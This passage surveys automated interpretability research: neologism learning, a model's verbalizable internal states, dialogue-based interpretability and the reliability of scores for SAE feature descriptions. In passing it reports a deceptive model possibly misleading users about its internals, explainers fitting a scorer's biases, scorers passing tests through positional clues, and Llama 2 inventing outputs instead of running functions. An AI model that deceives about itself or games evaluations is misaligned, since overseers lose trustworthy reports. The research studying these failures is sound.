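The results are also hard to apply to SAE features. A chess concept contributes to a plan, and grandmasters have years of practice at judging plans. An SAE feature may serve no purpose that a reader would recognize, or may be an artifact of the autoencoder. The grandmasters had to find a good move, whereas a feature's description must help a reader predict whether the feature is active in a given text. A closer equivalent would be to give people an intruder detection test on a feature, let them study many labeled examples, and test them again on new texts.

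### New words for language models

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also proposed a way to give a model new words. They add a token to its vocabulary and train only that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. Each training example contains an instruction that uses the new word, a response that shows the intended concept, and a response that doesn't.

In one experiment, researchers tried to learn what makes Google's model Gemma rate a response highly. They trained a new word on the responses to which Gemma had given its highest and lowest ratings. When they then asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Reading the responses taught the researchers something about Gemma's concept of a good response, but only informally. They noticed rich, effusive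 language in one of the "extremely" good responses and a refusal in one of the opposite kind.

A larger study, by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked a small Gemma model to describe words it had learned. The researchers then replaced each word in the prompt with a description and measured how much of the word's intended effect remained:

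share of gap closed = (score with description − normal score) / (score of training examples − normal score)

The long descriptions came from a twelve-question questionnaire, which another model condensed into a single prompt. The short ones were single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested.

| Intended effect | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
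| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A value above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training examples. On average, long descriptions preserved most of the effect and single words preserved little. The researchers produced the two kinds of description in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate length.

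In an early experiment, Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models consistently but people find them odd or unrelated.

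This result matters for automated interpretability because the explainer and the scorer are usually both language models. A description could in principle score well because both models interpret its words in the same unusual way, even if it would mislead a human reader. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses language models to test how easily other models can interpret statistical tools, acknowledges that it is unclear how well such tests measure interpretability for people.

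People already understand the seven concepts in the table, so the experiment doesn't show that models have concepts people lack. A less familiar concept in the same study was "more probable under a Gemini model than a reference response". A new word for it produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But the learner was a language model, so this doesn't show that a person could learn the concept.

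Using a trained word also differs from explaining a feature. The word changes what a model writes, whereas a description of an SAE feature usually has to identify the texts that activate it. Researchers could train a word on text that the model writes while they amplify a feature, but the word would then capture the feature's effect rather than what activates it.

### What a model can put into words

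If models could describe their own features, people might not need to discover the right concepts themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which parts of a model's internal state it can put into words. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a method they call the Jacobian lens. It begins by computing the average effect of a small change in the internal state:

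J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer and token, and h_final is its state in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 texts. Multiplying J by the matrix that converts final states into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the internal state in a token's direction tends to make the model more likely to produce that token, now or later.

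The researchers then extracted a vector for each of many concepts by asking the model to talk about the concept and subtracting its average state for other concepts. They divided each vector into a verbalizable part, made from 16 of the lens directions, and a remainder. The verbalizable part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but it had far more influence on what the model reported. When the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, the researchers swapped one part of the item's vector for the same part of another item's. Swapping the verbalizable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

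Models can also use information without this verbalizable part. In one test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" along the lens directions while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still did so in fluent Spanish.

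The other 93% is a share of the variance in vectors for concepts that people can name, not a share of all concepts, so these findings don't mean that people can't understand it. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can miss a concept that takes a phrase to express.

Whether a model can put a concept into words is a separate question from whether people can understand it. The model can break lines of text at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens, even though an observer can easily describe line length. The number does appear when the task depends on knowing it. A model may also readily produce a word, such as "lack", whose effect makes no sense to people.

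### Understanding through dialogue

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that people learn about a model by talking with it. Like a teacher, the model would keep track of what the user knows, choose examples slightly beyond that level, and correct misunderstandings. In one hypothetical example, a chess system detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then designs puzzles to teach a new concept at the right level.

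They suggest testing what a person has learned by asking them to predict new cases, such as whether neuron 1383 fires on a new input. This resembles the detection test, except that the predictions come from a person who has had a conversation instead of a language model given a written description. It could therefore show whether the person had learned a concept that nobody could yet put into a sentence.

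One objection is that a fluent explanation can persuade people without being true. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models don't know why they behave as they do, and that a deceptive model might mislead the user. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues warn that a model's description of a learned word may be unrelated or hallucinated. In a possible example from the Anthropic study, the researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its internal state, then began its answer for it with a claim to have detected one. The model's most likely next word was "elephant" even before they had implanted anything.

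Kim and colleagues suggest checking a model's explanations by changing its internal state during the conversation and comparing its answers with what happens. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with the results. They still consider methods that examine the network directly better suited to high-stakes safety work, because a conversation may miss important behavior.

The seriousness of the objection depends on how researchers measure success. People may rate a false explanation highly if it sounds convincing. This concern also applies when researchers judge their own agents' explanations, as with the feature about conceptual parallelism, whose explanation they called insightful. A better test is whether an explanation improves predictions on new texts, since a false one usually won't.

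Correct predictions wouldn't prove that the model's explanation was true, since a person might have learned the pattern from the examples in the conversation. A control group could study the same examples without the explanation, so that any advantage for the people who had the conversation couldn't be due to the examples alone. If both groups stayed at chance while a network trained on the same examples could predict the feature, that would support the strongest claim, at least for those people and that way of teaching. Kim and colleagues propose using language models as stand-ins for human users to reduce the cost of such studies, but this test would need people because it measures whether they can learn the concept.

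## Whether repeated experiment beats one attempt in a fair comparison

Comparisons between interactive and single-shot explainers also need controls, because an interactive explainer has several advantages. It makes more attempts, gets activations on new texts, usually receives the scores of its earlier descriptions, and uses more computation. The gains reported for SAGE and *Multi-shot AutoInterp* could come from any one or any combination of these.

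### Separating the advantages

Extra attempts can help a great deal even without experiments. Suppose a single-shot explainer writes n descriptions of one feature, a test scores them all, and researchers keep the best. Let τ be the standard deviation of the descriptions' true accuracies and σ the standard deviation of the test's random error. If both follow a normal distribution, the average gains over a single description are

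apparent gain = c√(τ² + σ²)

true gain = cτ² / √(τ² + σ²)

where c depends only on n and is about 1.16 when n is 5. With τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.03, which is roughly the error of a test on 200 texts, the apparent gain is 0.068 and the true gain is 0.050. An explainer with an average accuracy of 0.70 would therefore reach 0.75 by writing five descriptions and keeping the best, although the test would put it at nearly 0.77. Experiments would have to raise accuracy above 0.75 on new texts before they deserved any credit.

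A full comparison would include five explainers:

| Explainer | Descriptions | Texts it learns from | Use of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | 1 | Fixed sample | None |
| Best of n | n | Fixed sample | To pick the winner |
| Revision without experiments | n | Fixed sample | To guide each revision |
| Experiments planned in advance | n | Fixed sample, plus texts it wrote before seeing any results | To guide each revision |
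| Interactive | n | Fixed sample, plus texts it writes after each result | To guide each revision |

Each explainer has one advantage over the one above it. The last two, for example, differ only in whether they can adapt their experiments to earlier results. All explainers except the first should have the same token budget. The final test should use texts that none of them has seen and a metric that none of them used to revise its explanations, since an explainer that revises toward a score can fit the scorer's biases instead of the feature.

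Published comparisons cover only parts of this table. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one description per feature. In the SPAR study, the agent tied with Delphi. That study also included a script that kept the best of several attempts. The script came closest to testing the second row, but it chose the best attempt using the same scores that it reported.

### InterpAgent's win rates

One of the largest comparisons between refined and single-shot descriptions comes from InterpAgent, a May 2026 system described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026). The system starts with a description based on the feature's top activating texts. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the model. It scores the description,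 looks for the weakest results, and revises the description to try to fix them.

InterpAgent scores competing descriptions by ranking them on each of seven metrics and averaging the ranks. Three of the metrics are versions of detection, fuzzing and embedding similarity. For two more, a language model rates how well individual texts fit the description and how well the description captures the top examples. The last two compare the feature's activations on the two groups of texts, using a significance test and Cohen's d (the difference between the group averages divided by the pooled standard deviation).

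Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had the same language model write a single-shot description of each feature and up to four refined versions, then counted how often each version ranked first. A refined version ranked first for 83.3% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.5% with GPT-4o mini. The next table shows the share of features for which each version ranked first.

| Model and layer | Features | Single-shot | Refined 1 | Refined 2 | Refined 3 | Refined 4 |
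|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

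These rates need to be compared with chance, because the single-shot description had four opponents. If all five descriptions were equally good and their rankings independent, each would win 20% of the time, so one of the four refined ones would win 80% of the time. Claude's single-shot description won on 10 of 60 features, compared with 12 expected by chance. Gemini's won on 62 of 300, compared with 60 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the single-shot description won more often than any one of the refined versions.

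If the refined versions resemble one another, the chance benchmark is lower than 80%. If they were near-copies, the comparison would effectively be between two descriptions, and a refined version would win about 50% of the time by chance. A win rate of 80% would then be good evidence of improvement, and even GPT-4o mini's 63.5% would be above chance. Because the correct benchmark could lie anywhere between 50% and 80%, the win rates don't establish how often refinement helps. They also don't measure the size of the gain, since a description wins whether it is slightly better on most metrics or far better.

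One of the paper's cases suggests that near-copies occur. The single-shot description of a feature in layer 0 mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the feature responds to informal French. All four refined versions mentioned informal French in discussions of technology, in slightly different words. Refinement helped here, because the first description had missed the language.

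The same case shows how noisy the metrics are. The refined versions had nearly the same meaning, but their Cohen's d ranged from −0.72 to 2.53. InterpAgent writes separate test texts for each description, so one description can score much higher than another because it happened to get better texts. The detection metric uses only five activating and five non-activating examples. The fuzzing metric marks one or two random tokens in an activating text and counts how often a language model agrees that they caused the activation. Because the tokens are random, an accurate description should often lead the model to disagree, and three of the four French descriptions scored zero.

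InterpAgent's comparison also lacks the other controls. It uses the same metrics to guide the revisions and to pick the winner. In a test of token use on 26 features, refinement used about 16,900 tokens per feature and a single-shot description about 730, so the same number of tokens would produce about 23 single-shot descriptions, or fewer once scoring them is included. Even without those controls, the results would be much easier to interpret if Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared only the last refined version with the first description, because the win rate expected by chance would then be 50% however similar the refined versions were. Reporting the average difference in score on a common set of new texts would show the size of the gain.

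### Scores before and after refinement

A newer system, DAFI, does come with such averages. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use it to describe what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the output, and how the two are related. Its score for the first of these has two parts. Activation coverage is a version of generative accuracy. Boundary rejection is the share of texts written to fall just outside the description that leave the feature inactive. The input score is their harmonic mean:

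input score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

DAFI revises a description for up to ten rounds. On 250 features from Gemma 2 2B, coverage rose from 0.87 to 0.94 and boundary rejection from 0.80 to 0.93, which raised the input score from 83% to 93%. The weaker of these two measures did not change for 64% of the features and improved for 35%.

These gains also come partly from selection, because DAFI revises and retests a description that fails but can stop when one passes. Suppose every description had a true boundary rejection of 0.80 and DAFI repeated a ten-text test until at least 80% of the results were right. The average reported score would be 0.87 even if no description improved. With five texts per test, it would be 0.89. DAFI's 0.93 is higher than both, so some of the gain is probably real, but a test on new texts would likely find a smaller gain.

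Liu and colleagues also ran SAGE on 100 features and scored its descriptions in the same way. SAGE's input score was 78.3% and DAFI's was 91.4%. But DAFI's descriptions averaged 82.1% before any revision, which was already higher than SAGE's score after a long series of experiments. The gap probably reflects the test more than the value of experiments, because DAFI asks for descriptions with explicit exclusions, which boundary rejection rewards, and there was no reason for SAGE's descriptions to include them.

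More computation also helped. Claude Code, a general coding agent, worked on 25 features with the same set of tools. Its input score was 84% on a limited budget and 94% with no limit, when it used 4.3 times as many tokens. Both versions could run experiments, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of extra evidence, but it shows why a fair test needs equal budgets.

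Judging a description only by texts written from it can reward an incomplete description, as one feature shows. The feature's 45 examples on Neuronpedia, drawn from ordinary text, consisted mostly of the English word "the". When DAFI tested the model's entire vocabulary, one token at a time, it found responses missing from those examples, including to "InThe" and to Italian forms such as "Nella" and "Nei". The resulting description, about Italian words that combine a preposition and an article, had perfect coverage and perfect boundary rejection even though it left out "the".

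### Choosing experiments or receiving their results

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, March 2026) reports the closest test of whether an explainer benefits from choosing its own experiments, though it studied circuits rather than SAE features. Circuits are groups of components that together perform a task inside a language model. Most of the components in this study were attention heads, which move information between tokens. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the components involved in six such tasks and described what each group does.

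An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 investigated each component separately. It could see which tokens a head attended to, translate a component's output into likely next words, and swap in the component's output from a different prompt to measure the effect on the model's answer. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and chose its next experiments. On average, it made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

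The one-shot system used the same language model as the iterative system but did not choose which experiments to run. Haklay and colleagues ran the same kinds of tools on ten of the task's prompts, drew replacement prompts at random, and gave Claude all the results at once. This baseline is much stronger than an SAE explainer that is given only activating texts, because it includes evidence about what a component causes. GPT-5 then matched both systems' descriptions to the published ones, and the two systems did about equally well.

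The researchers argue that such a comparison scores only the final answer, not how each system reached it. The agent tested its ideas on new kinds of prompt, such as ones that replaced people with companies, while the one-shot system could not revise anything. This difference is real, but better research should eventually lead to better descriptions. A more convincing version of their argument is that the test was too coarse to detect an improvement. GPT-5 chose among two to seven published descriptions for each circuit, so a vague description and an exact one could match the same answer.

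The published descriptions may also be wrong. Earlier work had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that discovered this would lose points for disagreeing with the published description.

Memorization is a more serious problem. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the components of the circuit for the "Mary and John" task and state what each one does. For another task, it could guess a mechanism close to the published one. If both systems can already give the answer, experiments have little to add, and a tie is the expected result.

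To test how much the systems relied on evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance on the "Mary and John" task hardly changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. It then fell sharply for both systems, so both used the evidence. Performance may have held steady before that because the systems also relied on memory, or because the original pattern was still visible.

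Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a metric that requires no published descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. They exchanged the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what information it passes on (OV). The distance between two heads is

distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

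where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much an exchange changes the model's probabilities for the next token. A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, while a negative score means heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. The table shows average scores for groupings based on each system's descriptions.

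| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Mary and John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colors of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent did better on two tasks and the one-shot system on three, but most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. This result agrees with the first test. Neither system used this metric while working, which meets one of the conditions for a fair comparison, but the metric evaluates only how the systems grouped the heads, not whether their descriptions were accurate.

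The tie suggests that an explainer given good standard evidence may gain little from running more experiments of its own choosing. It is weak evidence about SAE features, because the comparison tested circuit components with a role in one known task. An SAE feature can respond to almost anything, so a standard set of experiments is less likely to include the ones needed to explain it.

### Functions with known descriptions

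FIND avoids disputes over the correct answer. Its overall result favors agents, but it also allows a more direct comparison. Schwettmann and colleagues tested three kinds of explainer. One received a fixed set of inputs and outputs, one started with no data and ran its own experiments, and one received the fixed set and could then run experiments.

They compared these explainers on two types of function. Entity functions, which score how closely a word is associated with a topic, are more similar to SAE features than relation functions are. Relation functions map one thing to another, such as a gemstone to its color, sometimes with an exception. To score a description, they had a separate language model use it to choose which of three examples belonged to the function, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

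| Model | Type of function | Fixed examples only | Experiments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Entity | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | Relation | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | Entity | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | Relation | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 70B | Entity | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 70B | Relation | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

On entity functions, experiments alone gave far worse results than fixed examples, and adding experiments to the examples did not improve GPT-4's results. The agents tended to start with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", from which they could learn nothing about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. If a topic fits one word in 500, an agent that tries 30 random words has only about a 6% chance of finding a match. The fixed set avoided this problem because people had chosen two of its ten words to fit the topic.

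Most SAE features are at least as rare, so an agent that had to find its first activating text by guessing would usually fail. SAGE and InterpAgent both start from texts known to activate the feature, so the relevant comparison in FIND for such systems is between the first and last columns.

In that comparison, experiments help mainly on relations, where they raised GPT-4's score from 0.74 to 0.92. For example, a function might return a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. Ten examples may not reveal that exception, but an agent can look for it by testing one region after another. The gain also depends on the model. Llama 2 hardly benefited from experiments and often invented a function's output instead of running the function.

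FIND meets two of the conditions for a fair comparison, since the agents never saw the score and the correct answer was known. It doesn't equalize computation or attempts, so several descriptions written from the same fixed examples might have matched some of GPT-4's gain on relations. The results also depend on the test. On functions that manipulate text strings, the GPT-4 agent's descriptions scored 0.82 when the judge had to choose among three examples, but its code reproduced only 23% of the functions exactly.

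Later work on cases with known answers is limited. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied InterpAgent to a small transformer with very few connections, in which other researchers had identified four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of them. It also described 14 neurons that respond to elements of Python code, and predictions based on its descriptions were correct for 75% of test texts on average. Accuracy was 100% for a neuron associated with error handling but no better than 50% for two of the others. The study had no single-shot baseline, so these results don't show whether the experiments helped.

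### Which features gain from experiments

Repeated experiment helps most clearly when a description names the right subject but is too broad. In DAFI's results, boundary rejection improved more than coverage, and it improved most in the later layers, rising from 0.74 to 0.94 in layer 24. Experiments correct little when the examples already show which token matters. In layer 0, where many features respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, boundary rejection rose only from 0.94 to 0.96.

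Repeated experiment can also help explain features that depend on a combination of words. One feature in layer 18 didn't respond to any of the 255,994 tokens that DAFI tried at the start of a text. When DAFI put "Despite" before each of them, 39 activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". Because the tokens were the same in both tests, the added word must have caused the difference. A scan of isolated words could not have found this pattern, although a good sample of ordinary sentences might have.

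Experiments don't help much when a feature responds to several unrelated things and the explainer keeps revising a single description. For one layer 4 feature that InterpAgent examined, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" both scored well. Its refined descriptions combined pharmacology with geometry, then added hyphenated terms and Spanish word forms, and all ranked below the original single-shot description. InterpAgent did find support for more than one description, and it reported the feature as polysemantic.

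The explainer must also be able to write a revealing test. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that language models are generally worse at this for abstract or context-dependent features. A single-shot explainer is likely to struggle with these features too, so experiments may be least reliable for the features where they would add the most. The conceptual parallelism feature in *Multi-shot AutoInterp* is a possible exception, although several attempts without experiments might have found the same answer.

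## Whether a low score shows that a feature is hard to explain

Researchers usually identify hard-to-explain features by their low scores. This works only if a feature that scores low once would score low again with different texts and another run of the same explainer. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this by scoring the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

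### How well scores repeat

The experiments used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features each. Gemini Flash wrote the descriptions and scored them on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the texts that express it are also the ones with the strongest activations.

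The researchers took texts from four collections, ranging from general web text to computer code. They also drew new texts at random from the same collection, replaced Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, and reworded each description three times. They measured how well scores repeated with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

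The variance between features reflects how much their typical scores differ, and the variance within features reflects how much one feature's score changes between runs. An ICC of 1 means that each feature's score is the same on every run, and an ICC of 0 means that a feature's score doesn't help predict its next one. Estimates can be slightly negative when one feature's scores differ more than the scores of different features do. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor.

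In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 | 0.650, 0.849 |
| Explainer | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.480, 0.289 |
| Text collection | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 | 0.122, 0.110 |
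| Random draw of texts | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 | −0.010, −0.078 |

Rewording a description hardly changed its simulation and detection scores, but drawing a new sample of texts from the same collection changed the ranking of features almost completely.

Each draw took ten texts at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, and the explainer wrote a new description from them. These descriptions stayed similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 for Pythia and 0.88 for Apertus, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for deliberate paraphrases. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced exactly the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, so changing the texts alone can change the score greatly.

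Some of the instability in simulation doesn't affect how the features rank. The average score of all Pythia features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 depending on the draw, and the five draws fell in the same order for Apertus. Independent random effects on each feature would have mostly canceled out in these averages, so something about each draw must have shifted all the scores together. The version of the ICC used for draws counts this shift as noise, even though it doesn't change the order of the features. Removing the shift, using the published averages and standard deviations, still gives a very low reliability of about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus.

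### Features chosen for their low scores

When scores repeat this poorly, features chosen for low scores will improve without any help. Suppose researchers pick Pythia features with a detection score of 0.52. The average over all features and draws was about 0.62, so on a new draw one should expect

new score = average + ICC × (old score − average) = 0.62 + 0.178 × (0.52 − 0.62) ≈ 0.60

The same single-shot explainer would appear to gain 0.08 if it were run again. This effect is called regression to the mean, and it occurs because a very low score usually reflects some bad luck in the choice of texts, which doesn't carry over to the next draw. An interactive explainer tested only on these features would get credit for the 0.08 even if its descriptions were no better than the old ones. The same effect could account for some of the gain reported in *Multi-shot AutoInterp*.

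Averaging several draws makes the selection more accurate. If one draw has reliability ρ, the average of k draws has reliability

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The last column of the next table shows how many of the lowest-scoring tenth of Pythia features would still be in the lowest tenth if each feature's score were averaged over unlimited draws. This calculation assumes that true scores and errors are both normally distributed.

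| Draws averaged | Reliability, Pythia | Reliability, Apertus | Correctly selected, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 59% |

If each feature is scored from a single draw, nearly three quarters of those rated hardest to explain would not belong in that group. Even with ten draws, about two in five would not.

A study of hard features therefore needs to use different texts to select features and to evaluate their explanations. Researchers could score each feature on several draws of text, select the features with the lowest averages, and then run both the single-shot explainer and the new one on those features with fresh texts. Rerunning the single-shot explainer is the essential control because it shows how much scores rise without a change of explainer.

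This problem doesn't affect studies that choose features at random, as SAGE did. Averages over many features are also much more stable than individual scores. The average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws. Unstable individual scores therefore don't undermine the finding that transcoder features score higher on average than SAE features, as long as both kinds went through the same procedure. Comparing papers that used different procedures is much riskier. Van der Ben and colleagues analyzed how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores. The type of SAE accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores on Apertus and at most 3% in every other case.

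A better test would probably be more reliable than the ICC figures suggest. Each detection score came from about 20 texts, so one changed answer moved it by about 0.05. Repeated scores for a single Pythia feature also had a standard deviation of about 0.05, while the features' true averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.02. The ranking was unstable mainly because the test barely distinguished the features.

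The prompts may have contributed to this. As printed, the detection prompt asks whether "the tokens are mislabeled", although the texts contain no marked tokens, and the simulation prompt asks for a single number per text instead of one per token. Fuzzing scores averaged about 0.54 for Pythia and 0.52 for Apertus, close to chance, so there was little difference to rank. Tests with 100 texts of each kind, such as those of Paulo and colleagues, should do better.

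A feature can also score badly on one collection of text and well on another. From general web text, Gemini Flash described one Pythia feature as "Descriptions of products, services, or technical processes", with a simulation score of 0.81. From Wikipedia, it wrote "Disclosures, revelations, or directives", which scored 0.44. If the feature specializes in commercial text, that would explain the difference, and a study based on Wikipedia would classify an easy feature as hard. Specialization is less likely to explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general web text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other no more than random choices would.

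### Rules that never read the explanation

A score can also depend on something other than the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that could pass the standard tests without using the explanation.

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2 small, each with 20 activating and five non-activating texts. The activating texts are 17 tokens long. The software cuts them around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. That token is almost always marked. In non-activating texts, the software chooses the marked positions with a fixed random seed and almost never marks the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, and ignores everything else, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 1,001 stored tests covering 500 randomly chosen features. The language models that had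 scored the explanations had a balanced accuracy of 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in non-activating texts were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 0.969 because non-activating texts had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

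The clue takes different forms in other software. Newer Neuronpedia tests for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token texts in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the score for the ninth-token rule's counterpart drops to 0.552. But in 27 tests of 12 features, counting the marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The current version of Delphi marks position 24 in every non-activating text and in only 4.3% of activating ones, so a rule that checks this position scores 0.978 on texts built with Delphi's code.

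That code has another flaw. It uses the same random seed to choose texts for the explainer and for the test, so the explainer was also given 10 of the 50 activating test texts for each feature. This favors Delphi's own descriptions over descriptions written from other texts. If the SPAR study used a version with this overlap, the overlap could explain part of Delphi's lead over the human experts.

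These rules show that a high fuzzing score is possible without an explanation, but they don't show that the language models took the same shortcut. Following the ninth token's mark would give the wrong answer on only 16 items per scorer, so only those items can reveal whether a model did this. The models usually answered them correctly. However, their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting marks worked well, so they may have used the number of marks to some extent.

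A small scorer that Chen trained on the stored texts shows how much a model can learn from such clues. It predicted which tokens were active with a correlation of 0.526 on features it had not seen. A copy trained without explanations reached 0.438, or 83% of that. On ordinary passages, where the active token was in no special position, the first scorer's correlation fell to 0.193.

Clues of this kind can also make some features look harder to explain than others. Suppose each text has 17 tokens and a rule predicts activity only on the ninth. The rule's correlation with a feature's activity is 1 if the feature is active only on the ninth token, always at the same strength, but √(12/80), or about 0.39, if a second feature is active at the same strength on the ninth token and the two tokens on each side. Even if both features had perfect descriptions, a scorer that relied partly on position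 would give the second a lower score.

To test whether the position of the peak activation changes the ranking of real features, Chen used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev predicted each token's activation for 49 features, first on the stored texts and then on passages of ordinary text cut at random points. The average simulation score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the rankings on the two sets had a Spearman correlation of 0.732, compared with 0.512 between the stored-text scores and the position rule's scores. Chen concluded that the position of the peak affects the scores but found no proof that it reorders the features. The test might have missed a smaller effect because it used only one scorer and 49 features.

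### Separating texts from tokens

OpenAI's simulation test sets combine texts that strongly activate a neuron with random ones, and the published files list the five strongest texts first. On 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, a rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five texts, and none elsewhere, had an average correlation of 0.227. GPT-4's published simulations, based on its own explanations, averaged 0.160. Chen found this rule after examining the data, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it did not see the order of the texts. The comparison still shows how well a simulation can score by identifying the right texts without picking out any active tokens within them.

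The simulation score has one part for each of these skills:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, computed after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' true and predicted averages. η² is the share of the variation in true activations that comes from differences between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

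Suppose two texts of four tokens each have true activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0. A scorer that predicts 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second does not distinguish between tokens within a text, so the first term is zero. Its r_b and η̂ are both 1, and the correlation is η = √(8/56), or about 0.38. Predictions that are the same for every token in a text cannot score higher than η.

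η averaged 0.288 for the 400 neurons. A feature's simulation score on such data could therefore be low either because the scorer failed to find the active tokens or because it failed to tell the texts apart. These failures suggest different problems with the description, but most studies report only their combined effect.

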